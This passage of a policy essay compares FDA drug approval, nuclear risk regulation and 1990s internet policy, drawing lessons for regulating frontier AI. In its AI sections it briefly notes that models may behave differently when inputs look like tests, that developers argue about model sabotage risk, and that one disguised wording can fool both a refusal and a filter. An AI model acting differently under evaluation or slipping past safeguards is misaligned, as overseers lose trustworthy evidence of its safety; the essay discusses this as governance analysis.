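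The deadlines may also have caused safety problems. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need a serious safety warning or to leave the market than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the finding is right, funding reviewers is a safer way to speed up reviews than setting deadlines.

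The Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent case. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, but saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew the results, at great expense.

### A different threshold for each disease

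The standard limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 2.5 percent, whether the disease is a fatal cancer or a mild rash. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculates, for each of 25 deadly diseases, the limit that would do the least total harm.

One way to design a drug trial is to choose its size and pass mark together so that the expected harm to patients is as low as possible. The calculation uses estimates of the harm from side effects if a useless drug is approved, the harm from the disease if an effective drug is rejected, and the harm to volunteers who get ineffective treatment during the trial. It takes the severity of the disease from a national study of the burden of disease, and it also requires assigning a probability that the drug works.

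A simplified version with a fixed trial size shows why the answer depends on the disease. Let Z be the drug's measured advantage over a placebo, divided by the standard error of that measurement. Z averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number d for an effective one. The best rule is to approve the drug if

Z > d/2 + ln(K)/d

Here K is the expected harm from approving a useless drug divided by the expected harm from rejecting an effective one, much like the ratio in Kaivanto's argument. Suppose half of candidate drugs work and d is 2.8, which gives an effective drug an 80 percent chance of passing at the standard threshold.

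| Harm from a wrong approval, relative to a wrong rejection | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 1.3% | 28% |
| 4.8 times as great | 2.5% | 20% |
| Equal | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One fifth as great | 20% | 2.4% |

In this example, an agency that uses the 2.5 percent standard acts as if a wrong approval were nearly five times as bad as a wrong rejection, whatever the disease.

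The FDA may be too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues find that the best rate is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard. Only about 1 percent of patients whose pancreatic cancer has spread widely survive for five years, so they lose little by trying a drug that fails and may lose a great deal if an effective one stays off the market. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly on average, the best rate is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is too lax. An earlier version of the analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), estimated the best rate for cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6 percent.

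The results depend on how many candidate drugs work. If 25 percent of ineffective drugs pass the test and half of 100 candidates are effective, the agency approves about 12 useless drugs and nearly 50 good ones. If only 10 are effective, it approves 22 or 23 useless drugs and at most 10 good ones. An easier test might also encourage companies to submit weaker candidates, which would bring the results closer to the second case.

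The FDA has shown some interest in related methods. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which companies formally combine new results with earlier evidence. But the first design in the guidance calibrates the trial to a conventional false-approval rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, presents as somewhat disappointing.

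### Would an FDA for AI work?

In their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?", Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and many different companies help build and use a system. They allow that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

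The lack of an agreed endpoint is probably the hardest problem. A cancer trial can count deaths, but a trial of an AI model can't count catastrophes the model has not yet caused, so developers measure substitutes, such as how well it answers questions about making weapons. These are surrogate endpoints, and no later trial confirms that they predict actual harm. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that test scores stop tracking what they should once developers optimise for them. A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test, a problem that does not arise with drugs.

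The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, although doctors may prescribe it for others. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and the agency's record with AI in medical devices suggests that this difference matters a lot. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of these devices as strong, but most of them use fixed algorithms for narrow tasks, which reviewers can still assess. The agency had not authorised any device based on generative AI. Governments could therefore more easily require approval for particular uses of AI, such as reading scans, than for the underlying models.

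Critics also point to the harm from delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a frontier model could do more harm than holding up a drug, because so many industries would use the model, and that start-ups, unlike big companies, cannot afford to wait. Experience with drugs supports the second point. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because customers would still have the previous model and would miss only the improvement during the delay.

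### Harm before sale

Approval before sale protects people from drugs because an unused drug doesn't hurt anyone. But an AI system may cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a test environment, so a rule that applied only at sale would not have covered it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first, partly to automate AI research, and perhaps never to release some of them.

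Other industries already have rules for this stage. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven of them and judged dangerous germs and toxins, new chemicals and pesticides to be the most similar to AI, because harm from them can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. In the United States:

- A laboratory must register with the government before it may possess certain germs and toxins, such as anthrax, and its staff must pass a security check.
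- A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Small amounts for research are exempt if a qualified person supervises the work.
- A company generally needs a permit to test a new pesticide on more than 10 acres of land.
- The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it, and normally has to keep away from crowded areas.

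These rules apply once somebody could get hurt, whether or not there is a product to sell. The equivalent for AI might be requiring developers to get permission before they begin a large training run or give a new model access to company systems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make a safety case before development starts. Nobody can test the model at that point, so the case would have to rest on the developer's security, its plans and the behaviour of smaller models. Drug companies similarly use animal tests to justify the first human trial, but they have decades of experience of when animal results fail to predict effects in humans.

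Regulators can recall a drug more easily than an AI model, because a model can be copied. In 1937 inspectors recovered all but about six gallons of the elixir. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file, and once a developer has published them or a thief has leaked them, a withdrawal order has little effect. Provisional approval is therefore much riskier for AI models than for drugs.

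### The parts that carry over

*Certified Safe*, another 2024 paper, is more optimistic about approval than Carpenter and Ezell. It argues that developers all build frontier models in much the same sequence, so a regulator could place checkpoints along the way. It also argues that approval suits a field in which companies know far more about their products than anyone else.

The second argument applies even if nobody can agree on the standard a product must meet. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that cannot sell its product without evidence will produce that evidence, whereas a rich company that only risks a fine can treat it as a routine expense. Requiring evidence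 before sale seems to be the most useful thing AI regulators could borrow from the FDA, and they could do so without copying its trials.

Researchers, not the FDA, developed controlled trials, and they did so before Congress made controlled studies compulsory in 1962. A British team published its randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. Leading scientists already supported the standard when the FDA adopted it, although Junod cites a 1951 estimate that 45 percent of trials still had no control group. AI has no test of comparable authority. If lawmakers required proof of safety now, an agency would have to accept weak evidence or refuse nearly every system.

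Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about a pill, which stays the same after approval, because a developer may change a model or the software around it within weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of both internal use and products on sale, with findings that lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. They describe four levels of assurance, but say that the top two, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

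Clear procedures carry over to AI more easily. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can appeal. In July 2026, the Cato Institute, which has often criticised the FDA, contrasted these procedures with the White House's improvised vetting of AI models, which it opposed.

For now, the 1938 law and the 30-day review before human trials may be better templates for regulating frontier AI than the full system of 1962. A developer would have to submit its evidence before a dangerous step and could go ahead unless the agency objected by a deadline. The agency would not need to define safety in advance, but it would need enough specialists to understand the evidence in time. The FDA lacked enough specialists until companies began paying for them.

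## Nuclear power: putting a number on acceptable risk

Nuclear regulators calculate the risk of a serious accident from what they know about a plant's parts, then decide how much of that risk to accept. They rely on calculation because decades may pass between serious accidents and they cannot test hundreds of reactors to failure. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can wait for a trial to show how many patients a drug helps or harms. The United States developed many of the nuclear methods, after a period in which one agency both promoted reactors and judged whether they were safe.

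### One agency for promotion and safety

In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. This dual role made some sense at the time, because there was hardly any industry to regulate and most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors.

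The two jobs came into conflict as utilities ordered larger reactors. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the estimate to as many as 45,000 for a larger plant, but the AEC did not release it until 1973. Around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor core in small-scale tests in Idaho. At the public hearings that followed, some of the AEC's experts testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

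Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Many supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split. They hoped for an agency devoted to energy supply during an oil crisis, and a regulator the public would trust.

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together much longer. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute this kind of regulatory capture in many industries to insufficient separation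 between regulators and the people who promote a technology.

### Radiation without a safe dose

Studies of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have shown that high doses of radiation cause cancer. For low doses, regulators rely on the linear no-threshold model, which extends the high-dose trend in a straight line down to zero. Under this model, half the dose carries half the added risk, and no dose is completely safe.

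In a 2006 review, the US National Academies estimated that if 100 people each received a 10-rem dose of radiation, about one would get cancer from it and 42 would get cancer from other causes. The table shows what this implies for smaller doses. The last column gives the study size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance.

| Dose per person | Added cancers, on the linear model | People needed in each of two groups |
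|---|---|---|
| 10 rem | 1 in 100 | about 38,000 |
| 1 rem | 1 in 1,000 | about 3.8 million |
| 0.1 rem | 1 in 10,000 | about 380 million |

The last dose is the annual US limit for a member of the public, and a study of it would need two groups, each larger than the US population. Regulators therefore have to make an assumption about low doses. The linear model is a cautious one because it treats harm that nobody can measure as real.

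The evidence just above this range is mixed. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory concluded that studies have generally not found significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly, according to Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026). But a 2023 *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose total exposure was below about 10 rem. Workers may differ in other ways, such as how much they smoke, so this result is not conclusive, but it makes a safe threshold near 10 rem harder to defend.

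If every dose carries some risk, doses already below a fixed limit are still worth reducing when it is cheap to do so. The NRC therefore set dose limits but also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. How low that is depends on what a reduction is worth. In 2022 the NRC adopted a value of $5,200 per person-rem (one rem to one person) for its own cost-benefit analyses. By that measure, a shield that would spare workers a total of 50 person-rem over its life is worth up to $260,000, so a company should install it for $50,000 but not for $1 million.

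### Calculating an accident before it happens

Estimating the risk of reactor accidents requires a different method, because these accidents usually involve several failures at once. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often each combination of failures would occur. They draw an event tree, which starts with a problem such as a power cut and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. To estimate the chance of failure at each branch, they use a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the faulty pumps, valves or switches and the human mistakes that could cause it.

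Here is one path through a simplified tree, with invented numbers:

1. The plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years.
2. It has two backup generators, each with a 2 percent chance of failing to start. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 2,500.
3. Without either generator, operators have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore cooling in time.

Multiplying these gives core damage once in 500,000 years. But suppose a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood. Both then fail about 1 time in 430, and core damage occurs once in about 86,000 years, nearly six times as often. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. Verma and Williams point out that engineers had decided the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators before construction began.

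A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed the first full analysis of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The team examined two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The study's summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

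Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Its main supply of cooling water had failed, and a relief valve had stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and the average radiation dose to people nearby was tiny.

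Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine breakdowns and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, though one meltdown couldn't show whether the study's estimate of the overall probability was right. A valve stuck open during the accident. A similar one had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had properly warned operators elsewhere.

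Such estimates can now be compared with more operating experience. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so if Fukushima counts once. With only three accidents, the 95 percent confidence range runs from about one per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000. After 70 years of commercial nuclear power, the accident rate is therefore still uncertain by a factor of 14, and the reactors differed greatly in design.

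### The safety goals of 1986

Three Mile Island also made it harder for the NRC to avoid saying how safe a reactor had to be. In 1986 it adopted two numerical goals, both of which limit the added risk to a tenth of one percent of a risk people already face:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. With the figures the NRC used, this is about 1 in 2 million a year.
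- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year.

Because these risks are hard to calculate for each plant, NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 400 reactors, about as many as operate worldwide, would have an average of 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of at least one in any ten years would be 33 percent. More than 30 countries have promised to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. If that meant 1,200 similar reactors, the same benchmark would allow an accident about every eight years, and reactors would have to be three times as safe to keep the interval at 25 years.

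The goals are targets for the NRC's rules, but individual plants do not have to prove they meet them. Britain uses firmer limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, its nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

A more serious weakness of the American goals is that they count only deaths from radiation. The Fukushima accident caused no prompt radiation deaths, so it would barely count under the first goal. But about 150,000 people left their homes, and Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath.

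### How much of the cost is regulation?

The energy economist Charles Komanoff compared 46 American reactors completed in the 1970s and found that the cost per unit of capacity rose 142 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1978. He attributed most of the increase to regulators, who tightened the rules as reactors multiplied so that the total risk would not grow with them. They were applying the arithmetic of the 400 reactors in practice. But Komanoff measured regulation indirectly, by the size of the nuclear industry, so anything else that changed as the industry grew could look like an effect of regulation.

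Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2020 study by breaking costs down into materials, labour and equipment. "Soft" costs such as supervision and engineering accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules. On recent projects, workers took up to 13 times as long as the industry had expected. Some soft costs come from inspections and paperwork that regulators require, so the breakdown does not fully separate the effects of regulation from other causes. Still, poor construction management evidently explains a large part of the increase.

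In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose sharply in the United States but fell slowly in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest payments and relied on Korean figures that nobody had independently checked. If the figures are roughly right, safety rules don't have to make each new reactor more expensive, though changing the rules during construction can be very expensive.

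Closing working reactors has a cost that economists can estimate. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the version of the study published in 2022, they estimated the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their estimate in an earlier version was about $12 billion and 1,100 extra deaths a year, so the result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

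Break-even analysis shows how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify the phase-out. If a severe accident would cost 500 billion euros, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the phase-out breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Germany closed about ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. Even at the historical rate of one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, closing them lowers that chance by only 0.25 points. The case against the phase-out is weaker if it sped up investment in wind and solar power, but the speed-up would have to be large to make up the difference.

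### Did strict rules prevent accidents?

No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since 1979, but this record is weaker evidence for strict rules than it looks. American plants have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years over that period. Even if the true rate were as high as one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a one in ten chance of having none.

Better evidence comes from how particular rules affected accidents. American and most other Western reactors had to have strong containment buildings, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material during the 1979 accident. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building, and the accident there spread contamination across Europe. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better control rooms and operator training, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and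 share reports of near misses. Unplanned shutdowns, which often precede more serious trouble, fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one.

The 2011 tsunami in Japan was about as high at the Onagawa nuclear plant as at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa's builders had put it on higher ground and it shut down safely. The company chose the extra height out of its own caution, not because a regulator required it. Such a rule would have seemed wasteful for the nearly 30 years before the tsunami.

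Strict rules also fail if regulators make exceptions. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for several weeks. When workers later checked, they found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power data centres for AI. His executive order of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and decide on applications by fixed deadlines. The order described the linear no-threshold model as unsound and criticised a "myopic policy of minimizing even trivial risks" for ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. The German study gives some support to the criticism about other energy sources.

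The NRC's proposed radiation rule, announced on 1 July 2026, keeps the linear model and the main dose limits but drops ALARA. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency considered setting a dose below which radiation counts as safe, but concluded that the evidence does not support one. Instead of ALARA, companies would follow a "graded approach", with stricter measures as doses get closer to the limits. The proposal also raises the limits on doses from a plant's discharges, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

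Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to requiring drivers to obey a speed limit and also to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the health physicist Emily Caffrey calls ALARA a fair idea that in practice forced companies to take ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, answers that without ALARA, companies will lose their incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public.

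Lyman has the stronger argument as long as the NRC accepts its own model. At the public limit of 0.1 rem, the model implies about a 1 in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer for each year of exposure, some 25 times what the 1986 goal allows. Actual exposures near plants are far lower, partly because of ALARA. The change also wouldn't save existing plants much money. Reason, which considers the proposal far too timid, cites the NRC's estimate that the industry would save $9.53 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per reactor. Any larger benefit would go to designers of new reactors, who could plan their shielding around a definite number. The rule could take effect in early 2027.

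The NRC has also changed how it reviews reactors. In March 2026 it finished Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced designs that relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) advises applicants to start risk assessments and safety cases early. In October the NRC decided that companies may reuse test data and analysis from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. It says it will still review each design independently. But the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work and has already stopped using ALARA, so some of the separation that Congress created in 1974 now depends on how closely NRC staff check the department's evidence.

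They may struggle to do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people. A rule published in November also narrows the work of the agency's independent committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule ends the committee's regular reviews of NRC safety research.

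### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator writes it and the regulator tries to find its weak points. This puts the burden of proof on the operator without requiring the regulator to specify every test in advance, which is attractive for a technology as new as frontier AI.

In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed the main arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. It could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it will behave well even though it could do harm. If AI became far more capable than people, the developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had proved trustworthy. Capability tests can support the first argument, but only until a model becomes capable enough to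 cause a catastrophe. The others need evidence that the safeguards work or that the AI can be trusted, which is much harder to get.

Some AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that reached certain dangerous capability levels. The next month, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low but not completely negligible. Outsiders can challenge that argument, but "very low" is not a number, and no regulator had set a limit on the risk.

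A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that the engineers who prepared its safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and so missed a design flaw that could start a fire. An AI developer that wants to release a model has at least as strong a motive to assume that the model is safe.

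### Numerical limits without failure rates

Applied to AI, the first of the 1986 goals would be extremely strict. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens, so the goal would limit that probability to about 1 in 2 million a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade works out to about 1 percent a year, some 20,000 times the limit. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 20 times the limit.

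AI companies do not generally set limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues find that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds do not specify how likely harm is or how much of it to accept. Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with, for example, their previous model or a competitor's. If each model in a series is 10 percent riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten increases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level.

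One reason for avoiding absolute numbers is that nobody has the data to support them. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because plants have tested similar pumps for decades. AI safeguards are new, and some have no record of sustained use. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they reflect which failures attract attention more than how often systems fail.

AI developers can cheaply run many more tests than are possible with reactors. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which is easy to do with software. But the result holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and attackers look for cases the tests didn't cover.

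AI safeguards can fail together, as the two generators can. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and a separate filter catches 99 percent, together they miss 1 in 10,000 when their failures are independent. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, such as a disguised wording that fools both, they miss about 1 in 900. Floods occur at random, but an attacker who finds such a wording can use it every time.

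Some researchers are adapting the nuclear methods anyway. One group cited by Ziosi and colleagues has built nine models of cyberattacks. It breaks each attack into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and uses test scores and expert judgement to estimate how much AI would help. As with the 1975 study, the most reliable result may be which steps matter most, since that depends less on getting the overall probability right.

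*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those about domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, and recommend risk limits set in advance, a single expert oversight body, and compulsory incident reports. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, and people disagree about its dangers. She argues that the comparison is still useful, because we also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For numerical limits, the lesson seems to be that regulators need incident reports before they can set them.

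### Pricing a disaster that has never occurred

Incident reports cannot cover disasters that have not happened yet. For these, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly to imagine more of the possible disasters.

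The example comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It gave them the wind speed and the area of contamination, and asked what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

In the simplest version of the model behind the proposal, the expected annual loss is the sum of each scenario's yearly probability times its cost. Suppose the underwriters consider three:

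| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 200 | $2 billion | $10 million |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | 1 in 5,000 | $1 trillion | $200 million |

The total is $260 million a year, whereas an analyst who relied only on past events would have put it at zero. But if scenario C is ten times as likely as assumed, the total rises to about $2.1 billion, so it depends mostly on the guess about scenario C's probability, which has the least evidence behind it.

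The Atlanta exercise doesn't help with that guess, because insurers were told to assume the bomb had gone off and estimate only what it would cost. Underwriters have a lot of experience estimating costs but almost none estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed stories help by exposing implausible steps, which could also correct exaggerated fears. But psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, as the proposal recommends, may reduce this bias, but it won't give the underwriters failure rates.

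## The internet and financial derivatives: two American decisions not to regulate

Nuclear regulators try to decide how much risk to accept before a plant opens, but in the 1990s the American government chose not to regulate two fast-growing fields, the commercial internet and privately traded financial derivatives. Officials argued in both cases that the markets were changing quickly and that clumsy rules could stifle them or send business abroad. The internet produced some of the world's most valuable companies, along with harms that Congress still cannot agree how to handle. Derivatives helped bring down one of the world's largest insurers within a decade.

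### Who answers for what users write

In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because the company removed offensive messages. After these rulings, an online service could either leave up everything, however vile, or take responsibility for all of it (Tuccille 2026, *Section 230's Legal Protections for Internet Speech Face New Challenge*).

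Congress removed this choice in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. An online service no longer counts as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts, and it may remove posts without losing that protection. *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online*, a Talking Points Memo opinion piece defending the law, notes that the protection does not cover federal crimes. The protection also does not cover copyright.

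Courts soon read this protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user posted ads for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and the ads gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to take the ads down. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL, even though he had told the company about the ads.

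### The 1997 Framework

The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, extended the permissive attitude to online business in general. Its five principles were that the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, any necessary law should be simple and predictable, rules written for telephones and broadcasting might not suit the internet, and the same principles should apply across borders. President Clinton directed agencies to follow these principles in future decisions (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

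The policy left some work for government, including preventing fraud, protecting copyright and ensuring competition. It was also partly adaptive, since the White House preferred to let industry protect privacy but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies did not do so effectively.

That condition had no date, no measure of success and nobody responsible for applying it. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed commercial websites and found that only about 20 percent of a random sample at least partly followed its four basic privacy practices. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a privacy law. The next year a new chairman dropped the request, and Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law.

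### How much of the growth did the policy cause?

The White House predicted in 1997 that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. American online retail sales were about $28 billion in 2000, just under 1 percent of all retail sales. By 2024 they were about $1.2 trillion, or 16 percent.

These figures don't show what would have happened under stricter rules. People in South Korea and Sweden took up the internet just as eagerly without Section 230. The policy probably had more effect on where the big companies started than on how many people went online. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in "How Law Made Silicon Valley" (2014) that American companies prospered because Congress and the courts protected them from lawsuits over speech, copyright and privacy that could have ruined competitors elsewhere. But the United States also had far more venture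 capital, leading research universities and a huge market with one main language.

American copyright law gives websites narrower protection. Since 1998 it has shielded them from claims over their users' copyright violations only if they remove material after a proper complaint. YouTube grew enormously under that rule, so companies evidently could thrive without a broader shield, though one may have helped small sites that could not afford lawyers.

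### Harms that surfaced later

The later complaints are mostly about harassment, fraud, the sale of personal data and the effects of social media on children. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, but the harm in other cases is much clearer. From 2016 a man used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand strangers to the home and workplace of his former boyfriend, Matthew Herrick. Herrick said he had complained to Grindr about 100 times. The courts dismissed his claims against the company, mainly because of Section 230.

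Section 230 blocked many of the lawsuits that permissive policies usually rely on, so companies had less reason to prevent harm and courts had fewer chances to define reasonable care.

By the time the harms were widely known, billions of people used services built around the shield. Congress last amended it in 2018, to allow more claims over sex trafficking. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, senators from both parties largely rejected full repeal but had no common plan for reform, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). One reason is that some critics think platforms remove too much, while others think they remove too little. Platforms that became liable would probably delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe, which neither group wants. Sunset bills in both chambers would repeal the law to force a decision on reform, but Congress has not passed them.

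Lawmakers have found it easier to agree on narrow rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) cites the Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. Courts are also changing the law without Congress. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not prevent a lawsuit from starting. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, object that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases before legal costs mounted.

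### The inquiry into private derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can use a contract called a swap to pay a bank a fixed rate in exchange for payments that rise and fall with market interest rates. Companies trade some derivatives on public exchanges and arrange others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, privately.

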